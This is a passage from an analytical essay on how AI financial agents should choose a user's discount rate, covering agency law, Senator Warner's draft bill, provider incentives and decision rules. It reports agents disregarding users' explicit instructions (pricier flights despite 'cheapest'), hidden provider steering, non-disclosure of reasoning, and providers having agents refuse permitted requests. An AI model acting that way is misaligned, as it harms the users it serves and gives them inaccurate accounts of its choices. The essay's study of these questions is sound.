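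The best case for correction concerns harmful habits. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company that defends an addictive service by arguing that heavy use shows what users want. They think a court could apply a "prudent user rule" based on research into addiction and well-being, and find the company negligent. The same defense might fail for a shopping agent that kept making impulse purchases at 2 a.m. This argument supports checking whether a habit reflects what the user wants, but it doesn't justify applying a lower discount rate to everything they do.

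### Who owes the duties when the agent is software

An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons, one of whom agrees to act for the other and under the other's control. Software can't agree to this. Riedl and Desai add that the penalties that help deter misconduct by human agents, such as fines and jail, can't be applied to a program.

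In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. A duty placed on the software would be unenforceable, and it would have no assets to pay damages. They also doubt that courts will treat the companies behind the software as the user's agents, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. They conclude that imposing a duty of loyalty on these companies requires new legislation or regulation.

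Benthall and Shekman argue that businesses that already have fiduciary duties, such as investment advisers, must design their automated systems to comply with the same duties. A robo-adviser's assumptions about its client's patience may therefore face legal scrutiny that a general chatbot's would not, even if both give the same advice.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the developers who train the models and the deployers who offer agents to users. The duty would cover only the tasks a user delegates, and it would start in regulated areas such as finance and healthcare. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, avoid steering users toward their own products at the users' expense, and get informed consent before using data for anything beyond the task. They would also need the user's consent before the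 agent takes certain high-stakes actions.

The consent requirement would help most with discount rates, because a user could correct a bad assumption before the agent gave up $2,600. Dividing responsibility between the developer and the deployer would be harder. An app may inherit an 11% rate from another company's model, but the app's deployer could replace that rate with one line of instructions. The deployer also knows more about the user and the task, so it seems the better party to hold responsible for an unsuitable rate. The developer should be responsible if the model ignores the deployer's instruction.

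Kolt notes that the duty to disclose is also hard to apply to AI systems. A human agent must disclose relevant facts that they know or should know, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI system knows or whether it reports this accurately. An AI agent that takes the $2,000 might give a plausible explanation but be unable to report the discount rate its choices imply.

### Senator Warner's bill

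The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft federal law that Senator Mark Warner published on June 29, 2026, would let consumers use AI agents from registered providers on large online platforms, meaning services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in at least one month of the past year. Agents would have to keep records of what they do and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The draft would also require an easy way for users to revoke an agent's access.

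Warner introduced the bill on July 21 as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It was still in committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) summarized it later that month. The firm's summary lists the same main duties as the June draft.

The announcement, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), promises agents that act "in the best interests of users". The draft is more specific. It prohibits an agent from managing a user's accounts or purchases in a way that

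- benefits the agent to the user's detriment,
- results in "any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user", or
- is inconsistent with the user's "directions or reasonable expectations".

The last two prohibitions can conflict over timing. Suppose a user asks the agent to borrow $500 at 24% for concert tickets. The reference to directions suggests that the agent should follow the user's own discount rate, but a regulator might see the interest as foreseeable harm. The draft doesn't rank these prohibitions. A cautious provider might have its agent refuse such requests, which would impose a normative discount rate in practice. Refusing is less useful when an offer is about to expire, because the user would lose the offer.

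Users couldn't solve this by signing a waiver, because the draft doesn't allow anyone to waive the duties. Under ordinary agency law, by contrast, a principal who knows the relevant facts can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The ban on waivers does protect users, because a provider couldn't defend an agent that pushes quick purchases by pointing to a clause in its terms of service.

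A more basic problem is that the first prohibition refers to benefits for the "custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software, but any commission would go to the provider. A court would probably read the prohibition to cover the provider, since it would otherwise have little effect. The draft also requires providers to take reasonable measures to ensure that their agents comply, and holds them responsible for a pattern of violations.

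Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill leaves open when an AI agent can legally bind its user and who pays when it exceeds its authority. If an agent accepts $2,000 for a user who wanted to wait for a larger sum, the user may have no clear way to recover the difference.

### How a provider can profit from the rate

Suppose the company that runs the user's agent also buys future payments, and offers the user $2,000 today for the right to collect the $2,600 in three years. With continuous compounding, if the company borrows the $2,000 at 5%, it will owe about $2,324 when the payment arrives, leaving a profit of about $276. An agent that discounts at 8% rejects this offer, and one that discounts at 9% accepts it. The company can therefore get the user's agent to accept by raising its rate from 8% to 9%, without lying about the terms.

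A commission on credit creates a similar incentive. Suppose a user with enough savings wants a $1,000 laptop, and a lender offers 12 monthly payments at 20% a year. The payments total about $1,112, and the lender pays the agent's provider $30 for the referral.

| Rate the agent applies | Cost today of paying in cash | Cost today of the loan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, the rate on the user's savings | $1,000 | $1,088 | Pay cash |
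| 30%, which the provider assumes | $1,000 | $948 | Take the loan |

At a 30% discount rate, the loan looks good for the user, and the provider earns its $30. The same assumption would help sell early phone upgrades, or monthly subscriptions that cost more over a year than an annual plan. Bad faith would be hard to prove, because plenty of people do appear to discount at 30%.

Providers can also profit when their agents encourage saving. Simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's thrifty advice were millionaires by retirement. An investment firm that charged 1% a year would then earn more than $10,000 annually from each of them, so it might gladly offer the same advice. Anyone who looked only for agents that encourage spending would miss this conflict of interest.

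A provider can also influence an agent through the system prompt, which users normally don't see. Riedl and Desai describe a user who sets a $500 limit for an item. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 and picks the more expensive one because its company has a deal with the seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. They note that OpenAI's published rules for its models in early 2025 ranked the instructions of platforms and developers above those of users. A hidden line such as "this customer likes to have things right away" could raise the discount rate an agent applies without mentioning money.

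These incentives are not evidence of misconduct. Genasci Smith and colleagues say Amazon doesn't tell users how its shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, weighs their interests against Amazon's profit margins and advertising relationships, but they likewise don't show that the agent steers anyone. They doubt that disclosure alone would solve the problem, since users often can't see the options an agent rejected. They also want regulators involved, because few people would sue over an $88 loss on a laptop even if they noticed it.

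### Agents that steer without a commission

An agent can work against its user even when nobody profits. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the emails or personal profiles of 32 imaginary users and had them recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programs. Each model chose from a fixed list of 200 options. The requests didn't reveal how rich the user was, and the researchers didn't tell the models to consider wealth.

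Eight models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable results. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gap between wealthy and poorer users averaged $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Wealthy users may prefer direct flights and lower deductibles, so the more expensive recommendations aren't necessarily bad for them. Averaged across the models, private information raised the price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poorer ones.

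When users explicitly asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything other than price. A human agent who recommended a more expensive flight to a client who had asked for the cheapest would be ignoring a lawful instruction, whether or not an airline had paid them.

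The experiment tested inferred wealth rather than inferred impatience, and it involved no real users. But it shows that an agent can act on a guess about its user instead of the user's request. An agent that finds overdue bills in someone's inbox might likewise guess that they strongly prefer money now to money later, and manage their pension on that basis.

A maximum price in dollars nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Blocking the agent's access to financial information also removed most of the gap. Blocking other information was less reliable, and hiding employment details widened GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. But an agent without access to its user's finances would miss the card debt that makes $2,000 now better than $2,600 in three years.

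## How an agent can set the rate in practice

An agent that can see its user's accounts can settle many choices using interest rates alone. The user's own patience matters mainly when they have little saved and can't borrow cheaply, and in those cases the agent needs a rule for choosing a discount rate.

### Five rules for one user

Suppose such a user's past choices fit a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.95, and the user has said nothing about this offer. The table applies five rules to the choice. The fourth row uses a default rate of 4%, about what a savings account pays.

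| Rule | What the agent needs | Choice | Typical error | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | A reply before the offer expires | Probably $2,000 | The user answers in a hurry | Busy users |
| Follow the revealed rate | Records of past choices | $2,000 | The agent mistakes a past shortage of cash for impatience | Users whose finances have improved |
| Follow the revealed rate without present bias | Enough choices to separate β from δ | Wait | The agent ignores a good reason to want cash today | Users with urgent needs |
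| Use a normative default the user can change | Nothing about the user's patience | Wait | One rate doesn't suit everyone | Impatient users who never change the setting |
| Refer the choice back when plausible rates disagree | A range of plausible rates | Ask | The range is too narrow or too wide | Users the agent never consults, or consults too often |

In every row, the error harms the user. The provider loses a customer at worst, so it has less reason than the user to care which error its agent makes.

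The second and third rules disagree because this user's present bias is strong. Correcting for the bias changes the choice on this offer only if β is below about 0.90. At 0.938, the average that Cheung, Tymula and Wang found for money, the $2,600 is worth about $2,090 and the user should wait under either rule. An agent would therefore need a fairly precise estimate of β for the correction to be useful, and a few months of bank records are unlikely to provide one.

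A default rate is the easiest rule to build, since most models can follow a stated rate. But few people know whether a default of 4% suits them. The agent could express the rate in dollars instead: "I'll wait three years for a payment only if it's at least $2,255 for every $2,000 you could have now." A user who finds that absurd will probably say so.

To decide whether to refer a choice back to the user, the agent first calculates the offer's break-even rate, which is 8.7% here. If every plausible rate for the user is above it, the agent takes the money now, and if all are below it, the agent waits. Otherwise it asks the user. With plausible rates from 3% to 30%, it would ask about any payment due in three years between $2,188 and $4,919. If a few concrete questions narrowed the range to between 5% and 12%, it would ask only about payments between $2,324 and $2,867.

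This rule makes good use of the user's attention, but it needs a fallback for when the user is asleep or ignores the message.

### Averaging when the agent can't ask

Suppose the agent thinks that 3% and 30% are equally likely and has to decide tonight. It might average the two rates and discount at 16.5%. But it is trying to work out how much the later payment is worth on average, so it should average the discount factors:

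D(t) = ½ × e^(−0.03t) + ½ × e^(−0.30t)

The effective rate is the single rate that would give the same factor, −ln D(t)/t.

| Delay | Factor at 3% | Factor at 30% | Average factor | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.970 | 0.741 | 0.856 | 15.6% |
| 3 years | 0.914 | 0.407 | 0.660 | 13.8% |
| 10 years | 0.741 | 0.050 | 0.395 | 9.3% |
| 30 years | 0.407 | 0.0001 | 0.203 | 5.3% |

The effective rate falls because the 30% case contributes less to the average as the delay grows. After 30 years it contributes almost nothing, so the average is about half the discount factor at 3%. Halving a value is equivalent to adding 69 percentage points of discounting, spread over the whole delay. That adds 2.3 points a year to the 3% over 30 years, but only 0.7 over 100 years.

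The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about public projects in 1998. He argued that when future interest rates are uncertain, governments should discount the very distant future at the lowest possible rate.

The shortcut doesn't change the agent's choice about the $2,600. The payment is worth $1,717 using the average factor and $1,585 using the average rate, both less than the $2,000 the agent takes instead. The difference is much larger for a pension. An agent would value $10,000 in 30 years at about $2,030 today if it averaged the factors, but at $71 if it averaged the rates.

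### What the average assumes

Averaging the discount factors treats a dollar today as equally valuable to the user whether they are patient or impatient. That is reasonable if the two versions of the user differ only in pure time preference. But the user may discount at 30% because their rent is due. A dollar today then does more good than it would for the patient version, so it makes more sense to treat a dollar in three years as equally valuable in both cases.

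If value is instead measured in dollars received in three years, a dollar today is worth $1.09 to the patient version and $2.46 to the impatient one, or $1.78 on average. The agent should then wait only if the later payment is more than about $3,550, compared with about $3,030 under the first assumption. The effective rate now rises with the delay instead of falling, from 19.2% at three years to 23.7% at ten and 27.7% at thirty. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that Weitzman's argument has the same problem, since averaging future values instead of present ones supports the highest rate for the distant future.

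Which dollar to hold fixed depends on why the user might be impatient, so the mathematics can't determine it. The user's bank balance is some evidence about the reason. The agent still has to compare how much a dollar matters to each version of the user, even though both are the same person.

### When a question is worth the interruption

The same two rates show how much each mistake would cost. The table again assumes a dollar today is worth the same in both cases, and gives losses in today's dollars, as the user would value them.

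| Payment in three years | Loss if the agent waits and the user's rate is 30% | Loss if it takes $2,000 and the user's rate is 3% | Better guess | Value of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,200 | $1,106 | $11 | Take $2,000 | $5 |
| $2,600 | $943 | $376 | Take $2,000 | $188 |
| $3,029 | $768 | $768 | Either | $384 |
| $4,000 | $374 | $1,656 | Wait | $187 |
| $4,900 | $8 | $2,478 | Wait | $4 |

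Waiting wrongly causes a larger loss than paying out wrongly when the later payment is below about $3,029, and a smaller one when it is above. The last column is half of the smaller loss, because an agent that doesn't ask chooses the action with the smaller possible loss and is wrong half the time. Asking about the $2,200 payment is hardly worthwhile, even though $2,000 is at stake, because the patient user would barely notice a wrong payout.

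A question is less useful if its answer can be wrong about the user's discount rate. The agent should wait for the $2,600 only if it is more than 71% sure that the user discounts at 3%. A question that correctly identifies the user's rate 80% of the time is worth about $56. One that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because no answer would change what the agent does. "Are you a patient person?" may well be too inaccurate to affect the decision.

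If the choice were between $20 now and $26 in three years, even a perfect answer would be worth only $1.88. A user who would pay $2 to avoid being asked would rather have the agent guess. But if the agent expects 40 similar choices this year and one answer would settle them all, asking is worth about $75. It therefore makes sense to ask a few good questions early, reuse the answers, and check again after some months, since the rates Wiegand measured drifted within twelve weeks. Asking before every purchase could also lead users to approve requests without reading them.

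### Mistakes the user can undo

The value of asking also depends on how long the first offer stays open. If the user can still take the $2,000 next week, the agent can ask before deciding. Even a user who discounts at 30% loses only about $12 from a week's delay, far less than the $188 a good answer could be worth.

Some mistakes cost less to reverse than others. If the agent wrongly takes the $2,000, the user can put the money in savings at 4%, but will still be about $345 short of the $2,600 after three years. If the agent wrongly waits, the user may be able to sell the right to the payment. If a buyer would pay $1,700 today, an impatient user loses $300 instead of $943, which is less than the $376 a patient user loses when the agent takes the $2,000. If both rates are still equally likely, the chance to sell means the agent should now wait.

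These figures can badly understate the harm of waiting if the user needs the cash for something essential. A missed rent payment can lead to eviction, and a discount rate fitted to the user's past purchases would not account for that. An agent that expects such a bill should treat it as a reason to ask the user or to take the money now, even if the average slightly favors waiting.

An agent can be useful without having the right discount rate. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study when people should delegate decisions to an AI whose values may differ from theirs. They prove that a person should delegate every possible decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead that person to agree with its preferences. But delegating one kind of decision can be worthwhile even when the values differ considerably, provided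 the agent is better informed or has better options. They give the example of a financial adviser whose fees the client would rather not pay.

A user could therefore let an agent with the wrong rate cancel duplicate subscriptions or find the cheapest seller, where every plausible rate leads to the same choice, but keep control of loans and pensions. However, Herrmann and colleagues note that a capable agent also faces different decisions. For example, an agent that can apply for credit in seconds will have more chances to get the timing wrong than a user who has to fill in the forms.

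### Households and other groups

The effective rate can fall with the time horizon even when the agent knows every rate exactly. A couple might own the $2,600 jointly, with one partner discounting at 3% and the other at 30%. If the agent weights the partners equally, the average discount factors are the same as before, so the couple's effective rate also falls from 15.6% at one year to 5.3% at thirty.

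Suppose the couple can have $1,000 in ten years or $1,100 in eleven. Using the average factors, the agent values the $1,000 at $395 today and the $1,100 at $416, so it plans to wait. If it gives the partners equal weight again after ten years, it values the $1,100 at only $941 and takes the $1,000. The couple has switched, just as a person with present bias would, even though the patient partner always wanted to wait and the other never did.

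Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed in 2015 that when members of a group discount differently, any way of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes and doesn't let one member decide everything will be time-inconsistent. In an earlier experiment, they asked people to choose on behalf of a group, and fewer than 2% chose consistently.

The agent could stay consistent by keeping the weights it calculated at the start for each year. But the patient partner's weight would then grow each year, from 50% today to 94% after ten years, and the other partner might well object to having so little say.

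In *Discounting under Disagreement*, Heal and Millner (2013) consider a planner who divides a shared resource efficiently among people with different discount rates. As the delay grows, the group's rate approaches the lowest rate among its members. If the rates follow a gamma distribution (a standard lopsided curve) and people's satisfaction from spending has a common mathematical form, the group discounts hyperbolically. Heal and Millner think this gives hyperbolic discounting by groups a justification it was thought to lack.

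They also find that such plans are time-inconsistent but "renegotiation proof", meaning the plans remain stable when members propose changes. The couple, for example, wouldn't both agree to switch to the $1,000 after ten years, because that would please the impatient partner at the other's expense.

A planner who can give different people money at different times can also avoid much of the conflict. If the patient partner has savings, they could pay the other $1,100 today and keep the whole $2,600 in three years. The impatient partner would get $100 more than from an even split of the $2,000. The patient partner would give up $1,100 for a payment they value at $2,376 today, a gain of $1,276 instead of $1,000. An agent for a household should look for this kind of deal before it averages anything. It should propose the deal rather than impose it, because the money comes from one partner's savings.

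An agent that is unsure of a single user's discount rate can show the same reversal as in the couple's case, if it makes the same calculation afresh each year. But it has ten years to learn the user's rate, whereas learning more about the couple won't make them agree.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell et al.) lists five things for the model to consider: what the user immediately wants, the deeper goal behind the request, unspoken standards that the user might not mention even if asked ("background desiderata"), the user's right to decide, and the user's long-term flourishing. A user's patience could reasonably belong under any of the five.

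Claude may voice concerns about an instruction it disagrees with but should then respect the user's wishes, much as a human agent must under the legal duty of obedience. Anthropic warns against technology that serves "people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment". It accepts users' reliance on Claude if they "would endorse" it "on reflection". One could apply that test to present bias, though Anthropic doesn't.

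Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, but they think rules work better when mistakes are serious enough for predictability to matter, or when not having a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Both conditions seem to apply to an agent that handles money, since its provider or a seller could profit from shifting its discount rate. Companies that build apps on Claude can adjust its default behavior, so any of them could set the discount rate, which the constitution doesn't specify.

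OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are still defaults that users and developers can change.

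*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the passage most relevant to patience. In it, OpenAI warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI says the model should consider how users might respond to new information or a chance to think, and that it can help them reflect. For example, a choice that seems harder now may better serve a user's "deeper commitments". But the model shouldn't treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

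That allows an agent to tell the user with a β of 0.7, "You said in March that you wanted to save more." If the user still asks for the $2,000, the agent should take it. The agent may advise the user against present bias but should not silently correct for it. OpenAI's new guidance on context similarly limits how an agent can use the revealed rate. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the model should use a person's history but not overgeneralize from it or let it override the details of a request. An agent would be overgeneralizing if it set the discount rate for a pension from late-night takeaway orders.

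The priority a model gives to different instructions also affects the rate. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranked developers above users and gave a later message priority over an earlier one from the same source. Mowshowitz reports that this chain of command is fundamentally unchanged. A developer who writes "use 5% a year" may therefore override a user who asks for 10%, so the developer should add "unless the user chooses another rate". A user who planned to wait for $110 but now asks for $100 should get the $100, because the newer instruction takes priority.

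Neither company's guidance on these points includes a percentage. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The $2,600 example would be a useful addition. As Constantin notes, OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so developers need to test what an agent does with a real offer.

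OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does, and to be able to question it. For a discount rate, the agent's settings could simply include a line showing the current rate and where it came from, with a button to change it.

### The parallel with attitudes to risk

Researchers have thought more carefully about the risks an agent should take on a user's behalf than about its patience. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning dinner. Both like a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, but they think they have only a 50% chance of getting a table there, while the mediocre one takes reservations. Nate tries the new restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only how they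 rated the restaurants and the chance of getting a table couldn't choose correctly for both.

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose two models for such an assistant. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool exists to achieve good outcomes, so its developer should set that attitude or limit it tightly. The right model depends on the relationship, as it does with human agents. Professional bodies regulate how lawyers treat their clients, while a personal assistant and their employer can settle most things between themselves.

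The same division between proxy and tool works well for discount rates. An assistant that books holidays could be a proxy that follows the user's revealed rate. A retirement product could be a tool with a normative default rate and limits on how far that rate can move. Users would then know which of the two they were getting, unlike users of most chatbots.

People's attitudes to risk also differ from what theory recommends. The standard theory of rational choice ranks gambles by their average value to the person. By that measure, a coin flip that wins 10 or loses 1 is as good as one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001, since both are worth 4.5 on average, but almost nobody would treat them alike. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that an agent has to take people's actual attitudes to risk into account, whatever the theory recommends. That is also a good reason to be wary of building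 zero discounting into an agent just because some philosophers think it rational.

But the agent's job is harder with time than with risk, because feedback is slow and the user's patience may change before it arrives. Kate can judge her assistant's choice the same evening, while a user whose agent waits for the $2,600 won't see the money for three years.

Patience also differs from risk aversion in having no safe direction. An agent that takes reckless risks can expose its developer to lawsuits and bad publicity, as Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, so a nervous developer can make it more risk-averse. But a more patient agent may leave someone short of rent, and a less patient one may leave them short in retirement. Doing nothing is also a choice about timing, since an agent that ignores an offer of early payment has chosen to wait, and one that ignores a bill has chosen to pay later.

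Discount rates are easier to set than risk preferences in one respect, because interest rates give an agent an outside standard for many choices about money. Insurance prices provide a similar standard for large risks such as fire and theft, but not for everyday risks that no one insures, such as a bad dinner.
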